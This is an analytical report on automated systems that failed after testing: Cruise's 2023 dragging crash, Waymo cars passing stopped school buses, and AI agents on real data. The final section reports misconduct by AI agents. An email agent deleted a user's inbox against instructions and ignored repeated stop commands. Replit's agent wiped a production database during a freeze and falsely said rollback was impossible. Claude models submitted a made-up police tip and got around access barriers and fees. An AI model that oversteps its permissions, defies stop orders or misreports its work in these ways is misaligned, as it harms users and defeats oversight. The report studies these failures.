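### Seventeen seconds at Fifth and Market

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove toward a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A woman stepped into that crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

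| Seconds | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk and starts to cross the Cruise car's lane | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
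| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders it to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again with her underneath | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled the scene.

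### Before the impact

The Cruise car had been tracking the woman for 30 seconds before she stepped in front of it, and it tracked the Nissan accurately too. A machine-learning model predicted their paths, which by 4.8 seconds before the impact were consistent with a collision between the two. But the planning software only checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own and, according to Exponent, did not check whether the Nissan and the woman might hit each other, so the car kept gaining speed.

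The Nissan carried the pedestrian on its hood, and she tumbled onto its roof. Within a second of that collision, the Cruise car's software was identifying her only intermittently. The car eventually braked because it detected something in the road ahead. This was a sensible backup because it worked without identifying the object, but it came late. The software ordered the car to brake 0.53 seconds after she landed in the lane, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

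Exponent calculated that the car had to begin braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact to avoid touching the pedestrian, which is exactly when she landed in its lane. Koopman concludes that the laws of physics did not rule out stopping in time. That is true, but a car that waited for her to appear in its lane would have had no time to detect her. To stop in time, it had to react to the Nissan hitting her. The Cruise car was then roughly 75 feet from where it later hit her, and moderate braking (0.3 times the acceleration of gravity) would have stopped it in about 35 feet.

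Exponent is more lenient in its summary, concluding that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with its own braking calculation, which leaves more than two seconds to react. The conclusion would be fair for a human driver, who typically takes two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and would then have needed another second to stop. When Cruise wrote in January 2024 that its car "unavoidably struck her", it was in effect holding the car to a human standard. But as Koopman notes, the industry usually argues for the safety of its cars by citing better sensors and faster reactions than people have.

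Koopman also objects that the car more than doubled its speed while the woman was still crossing its lane. The prediction model had correctly forecast that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. But California law requires drivers who approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as needed for the pedestrian's safety, and the extra speed left less time to deal with a surprise. Koopman describes a much more ordinary surprise that could have occurred, in which the woman noticed the Nissan coming and ran back across the Cruise car's path.

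### The pullover

Before the impact, the car drove unimpressively for a computer, but probably no worse than most people would have. It did much worse afterward. Exponent concedes that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and investigated before driving on.

The collision software first determined which part of the car had made contact, based on the tracked object's position just before the collision. The car's lidar sensors measure distance with laser pulses, but its own body blocked most of their view of the area right in front of the bumper. The only part of the woman in view was a raised leg, bent up and out toward the next lane, so the software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

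The software would have ordered an emergency stop after a frontal impact. It rated a side impact as less severe, so it ordered the car to stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic. The car was already in that lane, but Cruise's digital map had mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

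The goal of such a maneuver is a *minimal risk condition*, the stable stopped state that a driverless car is meant to reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The name is misleading because, as Koopman points out, SAE's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. The definition also covers the car's final state but not the harm it might cause while getting there. This car had already stopped, and it dragged the pedestrian in trying to reach a better stop.

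Pulling over after a crash is useful because a stationary car can cause a second crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco had complained for months about Cruise's cars obstructing traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design. But moving is riskier once a car has hit something, because a person may be underneath. Suppose, for illustration, that driving with a person underneath does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane for a minute. Moving is then the better choice only if the chance that someone is there is below about 1 in 1,000. Cruise's software had no good basis for putting the chance that low, because after a collision it treated any object smaller than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, and the car's lidar could not properly sense the space around the bumper.

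The car would not have had to wait long for advice, because remote assistants connected within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to notes from an internal Cruise review, which Quinn Emanuel could not verify, one assistant saw the woman land on the hood and recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps". In the 2025 blackout, by contrast, Waymo's cars blocked intersections while they waited for remote staff. Blocking a lane is still clearly a better mistake than moving the car when someone may be under it.

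The car might have dragged her much farther, since Cruise had programmed it to search for a stopping place for up to 100 feet. It stopped after 20 feet largely by luck. Her body resisted the car's motion and made the left rear wheel slip, so its rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels, and the car entered a state that Cruise had designed for malfunctions. According to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car's systems had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

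### A failure without a fault

Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed to the crash. A fault here means a departure from the design, such as a dead sensor or a program that stops running. The sensors worked, the collision software followed its rules, and the car carried out the maneuver those rules prescribed for a side impact.

Koopman calls the problem a functional insufficiency, a concept from ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles. A system with this problem can work as designed and still be dangerous, because its specification or abilities are inadequate for some situations. NHTSA made a similar distinction after the Williston crash, when it found no defect in Tesla's emergency braking because the braking had performed as designed.

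Engineers can find a fault by comparing what a car does with what its specification requires, but a pullover after a side impact would have passed that kind of test. To find the insufficiency, someone had to test the car with a person or dummy where the sensors could not see properly.

The finding of no fault is generous to Cruise. The mislabeled lane edge was an error in data that the software relied on, and recording a frontal impact as a side impact was also an error. A month after the crash, Cruise's own *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) described a defect in its collision software. Exponent also wrote that it did not have time to evaluate every relevant aspect of the driving software.

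According to Exponent's analysis, the software treated an identified pedestrian and an unidentified object the same way after a collision, so the car's failure to recognize the woman as a person does not explain why it dragged her. Recognizing her would have helped only if it had also led the software to work out where she was. In an internal message, Cruise's chief legal officer described the failure to recognize her as the main concern of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars.

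### Two input shifts

The crash involved two unusual inputs: a pedestrian thrown from the next lane, and a person under the car after a collision. The published investigations include little about what Cruise had tested, but it is fairly safe to infer that its tests had not properly covered either input.

The car's response to the woman trapped underneath it matters more than the initial collision. When she landed in its lane, the car had less than a second to respond, and most human drivers would probably have hit her too. Once it had stopped, it only had to stay where it was to keep from dragging her, which didn't require reacting quickly or even identifying her correctly.

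A person can also end up under a car in many ways without a second driver being involved. A cyclist might slip in front of it, or someone might be lying drunk in the road. When Cruise recalled the software, it defined the defect in roughly these terms. It wrote that the car could wrongly pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path, however the pedestrian got there.

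Before filing the recall, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise searched its past driving data and ran extensive simulations. It estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each recalled vehicle drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover nearly 35 million miles a year. That would mean anywhere from one such collision every three years to three or four a year, and Cruise was hoping to expand.

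Cruise said its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles before the crash. At one collision per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in that distance is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent. At one per 100 million miles, it is about 5 percent. The crash was therefore unlucky but not extraordinary, at least at the higher rate. Cruise's estimate of the collision rate is rough, because the company made it just after one such crash and did not publish its calculations.

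Driving on public roads was also a poor way to find the problem in advance. By the rule of three, 5 million miles without such a collision would have shown only that the rate was below about one in 1.7 million miles. A staged test with a dummy could have checked the car's response directly.

### The "edge case" and the "insane hypothetical"

The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve how the cars detected pedestrians underneath them or outside the area right around them. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided that the data did not justify this, given the cars' overall safety record. According to Quinn Emanuel, Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case".

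That morning, Vogt had also suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place. West suspected that it would have stopped before hitting the woman. This may well be right, since the Cruise car had tracked her accurately while she was walking. It is relevant to whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers overall, but not to whether Cruise should have kept running cars that might drive off with someone underneath.

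Koopman says Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" about the difficulty of tracking a pedestrian in a crash like this one. In the original messages, which Luu transcribed, the phrase appears in a narrower context. After a meeting with the DMV, the company's deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, scoffed at the idea that a Cruise car should predict another driver's hit-and-run and brake accordingly. A government affairs executive replied that the regulators tended to ask "insane hypotheticals", and Fenrick agreed. Neither was talking about the dragging. Fenrick went on to say that the "bigger concern" was that no regulator had really noticed that the car moved after running over the woman.

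The staff therefore dismissed only the thrown pedestrian as far-fetched. They were partly right, since nobody can test every way in which one car might throw a person in front of another. But the Cruise car did not have to predict a hit-and-run, because it had nearly three seconds to respond to a collision that its cameras had recorded.

Nobody seems to have questioned the idea that a car should stay still with a person under it. In Cruise's meeting with NHTSA, someone remarked that moving was the last thing you would want to do in that situation. Participants disagree about whether the speaker was a regulator or Matthew Wood, the Cruise engineer who presented the video, but they recall that the other side agreed.

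Koopman argues more broadly that developers' sense of which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. Almost any real crash sounds implausible when described in full, because each detail (the driver who doesn't brake, the tumble over the roof, the raised leg) makes that exact sequence less likely. A hazard analysis avoids this problem because engineers start from a dangerous state, such as a car moving with a person underneath, and work out what would prevent it regardless of how the person got there. Cruise's estimate of one collision per 10 million to 100 million miles covers that broader set of cases, so the rate is much higher than intuition about the October 2 sequence would suggest.

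Koopman proposes that after a collision, a car should stay still until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath. Usually this would mean a brief wait for a remote assistant. More cars would block traffic after harmless bumps, but collisions are infrequent enough that this seems a minor drawback.

Koopman also thinks Cruise removed the human safety drivers from its cars too early, and that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. The claim about the dragging is convincing, since a person in the driver's seat would have felt and heard the car run over someone. Whether a safety driver could have prevented the first impact is more doubtful, because the Tesla crashes show how poorly people watch the road when a car does most of the driving. Exponent's reaction times also suggest that even an attentive driver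 would have struggled to react in time if the Nissan's collision was the first warning.

### Disclosure, recall and closure

Cruise's focus on the Nissan also affected what it told the public. At 3:45 on the morning after the crash, Wood posted in an internal channel that the robotaxi had driven forward after stopping. Later that morning, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging. Yet Cruise kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the robotaxi had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. In meetings with regulators, Wood played, or tried to play, a video of the whole crash over a faulty home internet connection. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging in those meetings, and the company's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted it. San Francisco officials saw the video without interruptions and noticed the second movement themselves.

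Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not find that employees had set out to mislead the regulators, whom it did not interview. Smith argues that Cruise certainly misled the public and that this became intentional at some point. The evidence supports Smith, since senior executives knew about the dragging when they decided not to correct the company's press statement.

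On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for its public service (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The agency said it did so because the pullover suggested Cruise's cars might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and because the company had failed to disclose the maneuver. Cruise halted its driverless cars in other states two days later. By then, cars with the same collision software had stayed on the road for more than three weeks after the crash.

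Cruise filed its recall on November 2. The company said that with the updated software, the car would have remained stationary on October 2, but still called the crash a "singular incident". Vogt resigned, and Cruise cut 24 percent of its workforce.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency closed its own investigation in January 2025, partly because of the recall and partly because Cruise had ceased operations. The agency counted five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. That count is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's description of the October 2 crash as Cruise's first pedestrian injury, unless the other two injuries came later. NHTSA did not date the collisions.

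## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

A stopped school bus is a more ordinary sight than the airborne pedestrian in the Cruise crash, and American drivers learn the rule for it. When a bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, drivers must stop and stay stopped until the lights go off and the sign folds away. During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly broke this rule in Atlanta and Austin, in some cases after the company had updated the software on every affected car. None of the cars hit anyone in these incidents.

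### From the Atlanta video to the recall

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. The car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A local television station aired video of the incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

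In 2024, Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who passed illegally, Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On November 5, 2025, Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place to solve the problem of its cars passing stopped buses. On November 20, the district replied in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, a Waymo car drove on while a student who had crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road for about four hours every morning and four every afternoon, but Waymo refused.

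Those five violations are weak evidence against the update because the cars may still have had the old software. Waymo installed the update in stages between November 5 and 17, according to its own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 violations to November 14 or earlier. Waymo's letter was premature, but the first good reason to doubt the update itself was a violation on December 1, described in a Reuters article in the AI Incident Database.

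Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. The filing lists the November update as the remedy, so the recall brought no new software, although Koopman and others have counted it as a second failed fix.

### Waymo's explanation

Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses. In the recall filing, the company wrote that a software release dated August 20 had changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The feature for clearing the way predated the August release, and Waymo wrote that it had not caused this behavior before then.

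Very little is public about how Waymo tested that release. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for every relevant test and simulation, and for the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public. In a separate inquiry into a collision near a school, the answer about testing is blank in the published version of Waymo's reply. The recall filing mentions only that Waymo released the November update after "successful validation".

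Waymo released the new software the day after Austin's schools reopened, so any road tests over the summer would have encountered few buses with children getting on or off. Waymo had also launched its service in both cities that year, according to *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*. Simulated buses could have filled this possible gap, but only if some of them led the software to predict that they were about to pull away. Waymo may have simulated thousands of buses without creating that situation.

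Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation does not match the videos. In many of them, the car never visibly stopped or slowed down. Cars that stopped and then drove on generally weren't making room for the bus, which had no reason to move while children were boarding. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's bus service, similarly told Ekbatani that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some didn't stop at all.

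The defect may not explain all the violations. Waymo attributed 12 citations to it, all between September 25 and November 14, but Austin had recorded 19 violations by then. The other seven may have occurred before the August release reached Austin, or Waymo may not have received citations for them. They may also have had a different cause, in which case correcting the mistaken prediction would have fixed only part of the problem. However, Waymo wrote that the update contained "other enhancements" for school buses, without listing them.

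In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman writes that if the behavior was old, Waymo had either missed it or left it unfixed. If it was new, Waymo's validation had failed to catch it, and the miles its cars had driven on earlier software were not evidence that the current software was safe around school buses. Waymo says the behavior was new, so Koopman's point about the miles holds. The 100 million miles are still good evidence about abilities that the August release did not affect, but outsiders can't easily tell which abilities those are.

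### Flashing lights in a parking lot

Drivers who stop at a stop sign on a post can go when the way is clear, but they must stay stopped for the same sign on a school bus. A system that confused the two would stop for the bus and then drive past it, which is what some of the videos show. Waymo's explanation would account for the same behavior, so footage from a camera on the bus isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

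The car also has to recognize whether the bus is loading or just standing in traffic. Bus makers use different lamps and flash patterns, and strobes are dark most of the time. If one is lit for a tenth of each cycle, a single camera frame has a 90 percent chance of showing it dark, so the software has to combine several frames. The stop arm helps, but another vehicle can hide it, and it is nearly edge-on from some angles.

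In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours there. Hafezizadeh described the session as a test of the software, but Waymo called it "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*. If Waymo needed more data on lights, it probably suspected that its cars sometimes failed to recognize an active bus, but it described a different defect in the recall.

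Hafezizadeh was disappointed that two or three more violations followed the session. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists three between December 11 and 19. Waymo might not have had time to use the new data by then, so these violations don't show that the session was useless.

The parking lot session was useful for recording lamps and stop arms from many angles, but it was poorly suited to reproducing the mistaken prediction in the recall filing, an error that depended on the software expecting the bus to move. The session also could not show how the cars would behave on a busy street where other drivers were ignoring the bus.

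### The remote assistant's answer

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car passed the bus, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

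The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all.

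Waymo's software did fairly well here, since it stopped the car and requested help when most nearby drivers didn't stop. The human assistant made the decisive mistake, so changing how the car predicts a bus's movements would not have prevented this violation. A test of the car alone could have recorded the stop and the request as a success. Testing the whole system would also have to cover the assistant, the video the assistant sees and the rule for acting on the reply.

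The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". The video might have been unclear, or the strobes might have been off when the assistant looked. Four cars had already driven past the bus, which could have made it look inactive. But the stop arms were out the whole time, so an assistant with a clear view should have been able to answer correctly.

Waymo could also have limited the effect of a wrong answer by keeping the car stopped until a second assistant agreed or the stop arm folded away. Suppose the car's software puts the chance of an active school bus at 90 percent, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98 percent of the time. If one assistant answers "No", the chance that the bus is active is still (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98), or about 16 percent. That is far too high to drive past when the alternative is usually a short wait. But extra requests for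 confirmation were the problem during the San Francisco blackout, so Waymo would need enough assistants to make such a rule work when requests surge.

Five weeks earlier, in a December letter, NHTSA had asked for the criteria the car or a remote assistant uses to decide whether the car may proceed despite a stopped school bus.

### How many violations, and when

Published counts of violations in Austin differ, mostly because they date from different weeks. The district's total in mid-January was 24, which matches the 19 violations in the November letter plus one on December 1, three later that month and one on January 12. Education Week (2026) reported 23 at about the same time and did not explain the difference. The NTSB also lists an incident on January 14 involving a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing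 Austin school bus* reports one on March 25. These two bring the count to at least 26 if the district's total was right.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) still listed 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Those 19 appear to be the ones in the district's letter, which all happened before the update was complete, so they can't be the incidents NHTSA was describing.

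Only seven of the 26 Austin incidents have public dates after November 17. NHTSA therefore either knows of many later incidents that are not public or left out many of the earlier ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency marked its total as confidential and listed eight citations from Austin. These might be the citations issued since the update, but the filing does not date them.

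The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and schools were then open for roughly 35 weeks before the recall query. If the two periods had equal numbers of incidents, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three quarters. That would still be a poor result for a fix meant to stop the behavior.

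Waymo said in November 2026 that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March. Bot Mutiny could not check this, but if true, it is fairly strong evidence of a change in Austin, where every bus has a camera. Austin recorded seven violations in the 18 weeks after the update, or about 0.4 a week. At that rate, it would have recorded about eight more over the next 20 or so school weeks, and if violations occur independently, the chance of none is e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. Either Waymo's cars got better at handling school buses, or they met fewer of them. The claim is weaker evidence about cities where buses have no cameras, because violations there can easily go unrecorded.

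### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's main defense is its overall safety. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported the company's claim that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, was also confident that its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses. The pedestrian figure doesn't establish this, because a car can be very good at avoiding pedestrians in general and still be bad at one kind of stop, especially if that stop makes up a tiny share of its driving.

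Koopman reached the opposite conclusion with a rough calculation. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to drivers who passed its stopped school buses, about one for every 100 local drivers. Waymo had 24 violations and about 200 cars in the city, or 12 for every 100 cars. Koopman added that about 98 percent of people who received one citation in the first semester did not receive a second.

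That comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and an estimated 2,000 vehicles work out to about 1,000 miles a week for each Waymo car, compared with a little over 200 for a typical American car. Adjusting for mileage reduces the gap from a factor of 12 to between two and three. But Ekbatani's article suggests that the 7,000 violations cover a full year, while Waymo's 24 occurred over about half a school year, which would roughly double the adjusted gap.

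Waymo's cars were therefore probably worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses in the fall of 2025, though by less than Koopman's figures suggest. Violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would be a better measure than violations per car or per mile. NHTSA requested the number of encounters, and Waymo could support its claim by publishing it.

The 26 passes without a collision are some evidence of safety, but by the rule of three they only put the chance of a collision below about 12 percent per pass, at 95 percent confidence. Waymo pointed out that its sensors for detecting pedestrians worked throughout, so a car that wrongly passed a bus could still brake for a child it detected. But a child can step out from behind a bus with very little warning, and the law makes drivers wait so that nobody's safety depends on braking in time.

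### Dark signals and closed ramps

The San Francisco power failure, in the same month as the school-bus recall, also exposed a weakness in Waymo's remote assistance. A surge of requests made replies too slow. In Austin, an assistant replied while the bus was still loading, but the reply was wrong. Testing for slow replies requires many simultaneous requests, while a single request with a misleading view of the bus could reveal the kind of error made in Austin.

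In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driving systems because the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026)). Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. The road itself was familiar, but the temporary closure meant the car was no longer allowed to use it, just as a school bus's stop arm overrides a rule that would normally apply.

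Waymo had not finished a software fix when it announced that recall, so it restricted freeway driving in the meantime. It had also tightened its weather limits that spring, after finding that its cars could slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water. But in Austin, its cars kept driving during school-bus hours while it worked on the problem. If Waymo had stopped them, it would have lost about eight hours of service every school day, including both rush hours.

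## AI agents given real inboxes, databases and websites, 2025 and 2026

An AI agent built on a language model can cause harm in more ways than a Waymo car, which can do so only by moving or by blocking the way. Depending on which tools its user has connected, the agent can delete email, change a database or fill in a web form.

Such an agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's instructions and a record of the work so far, and writes an action, such as a search or a command. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the model chooses its next action. Most of the agent's input therefore comes from its own earlier actions, which makes it very hard to list in advance. If each action can have three results, a task of 20 actions can unfold in about 3.5 billion ways. A chatbot's replies also become part of its next input, but an agent's actions change things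 outside the conversation too. For example, if the agent deletes a file, it has to carry out later steps without it.

### A large inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let OpenClaw, an AI agent she ran on her own Mac mini, work on her main inbox. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts on X, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Fortune (2026) reported that this arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent began deleting mail without asking.

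Yue noticed within minutes because the agent's commands appeared in a chat on her phone. Her screenshot shows that she asked what it was doing at 6:00 p.m. and told it to stop three times over the next three minutes. It kept trying to trash every message older than February 15 that wasn't on its keep list. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. TechBriefly (2026) put the loss at more than 200 emails, while Fortune wrote that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The commands in the screenshot refer to trashing messages, so many of them may have been recoverable.

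Yue said that the real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that this had removed her instruction. A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, a limit called its context window. An agent's record of its work grows with every batch of emails it reads. When the record gets close to the limit, the program replaces the older part with a summary, a process called *context compression*, or compaction. Anything the summary leaves out is no longer part of the agent's input. The summary will probably preserve the task, because nearly every step in the record is about sorting mail, but it can more easily drop a restriction that the user stated once, at the beginning.

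Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens and each email adds 500. A test inbox of 40 emails takes up 20,000 tokens, so a session that starts with an empty record never triggers compression, and even weeks of such trials would not reveal whether the instruction survives it. An inbox of 5,000 emails takes up 2.5 million tokens, so the agent has to compress its record about 12 times. If each summary has a 90 percent chance of keeping the instruction, the chance that it survives all 12 is 0.9^12, or about 28 percent.

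ChatGPT's safeguards also weakened in long conversations, but they came largely from the model's training, whereas Yue's safeguard was a sentence in the record that a summary could delete.

The website CoClaw points out that nobody has independently confirmed that compression was the cause. Another user on X suggested that Yue might have left in other instructions telling the agent to be proactive. She replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Compression also doesn't explain well why the agent ignored her messages telling it to stop, because those messages were new. The program may not have passed them to the model until it had finished what it was doing, or the model may have given them too little weight. CoClaw treats requiring approval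 and being able to stop an agent as separate problems, which seems right. Yue needed both, and she had apparently never had to stop the agent in the middle of a job during her weeks of trials.

Afterward, the agent edited its memory file, presumably to record the rule. According to 3DTested, the file's contents effectively survive compression. There is no clear public record of OpenClaw's developers changing the program in response.

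Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". That seems a little harsh, since she had tried the agent on unimportant mail first. But the trial inbox was small, and the failure turned out to depend on inbox size. She could have tested the agent on the real inbox with permission to read messages but not delete them.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying it out. Lemkin had spent nine days with the agent building a web app for a database of business contacts, according to an article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then told it to freeze the code, and returned to the project to find the data gone. The lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs.

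The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible. But Lemkin posted on July 18 that the rollback had worked, as LatestLY reported. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options, according to Fortune (2025). If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

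Software developers usually test changes on a development database and keep real data in a separate production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". Wiping and rebuilding a development database is fairly routine and loses only sample data, but the same command does real damage in production. The text the agent receives beforehand may look much the same in both cases. It isn't publicly clear whether Replit had ever tested the agent on a project with live data and a freeze in force.

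By July 20, Replit had started separating development and production databases automatically. It also improved its rollback system and began developing a planning-only mode, in which users can talk to the agent without risking their live code. Masad promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV.

Separating the databases is the most convincing of these changes because it does not depend on the agent following instructions. If an agent breaks a clear instruction once in 10,000 actions, a project with 1,000 actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one violation. Better training might reduce that chance, but if the agent has no access to the production database, a violation cannot destroy it. Before July, the freeze seems to have been only an instruction, with no technical enforcement.

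### Claude on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed another group of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. They occurred in Anthropic's own tests and internal work, not in a released product, so they are not strictly cases of systems that passed their tests and failed afterward. But the websites were real, and some belonged to federal, state and local government agencies that had not agreed to take part in a test. An agent working for a customer would encounter the same kinds of pages.

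In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the site contained no description of the perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms.

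The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), though Anthropic's own report gives October 8. The police, who had not known about the tip until then, called the delay "unacceptable". They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them (police statement in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The tip therefore did little harm, but this was partly luck, since a more detailed one might have passed the spam filter and taken up a detective's time.

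Anthropic describes most of its other examples as "persistence", meaning that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it ran commands on the university's server. Another, helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Claude also got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

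The obstacle was probably the important difference between these cases and an easy test. Real websites go offline, charge money and refuse requests, but an agent tested with working tools and free data never has to choose between giving up and going around such a barrier.

Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other runs that might have had internet access. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how often Claude behaves this way. The review was unfinished when Anthropic published the report.

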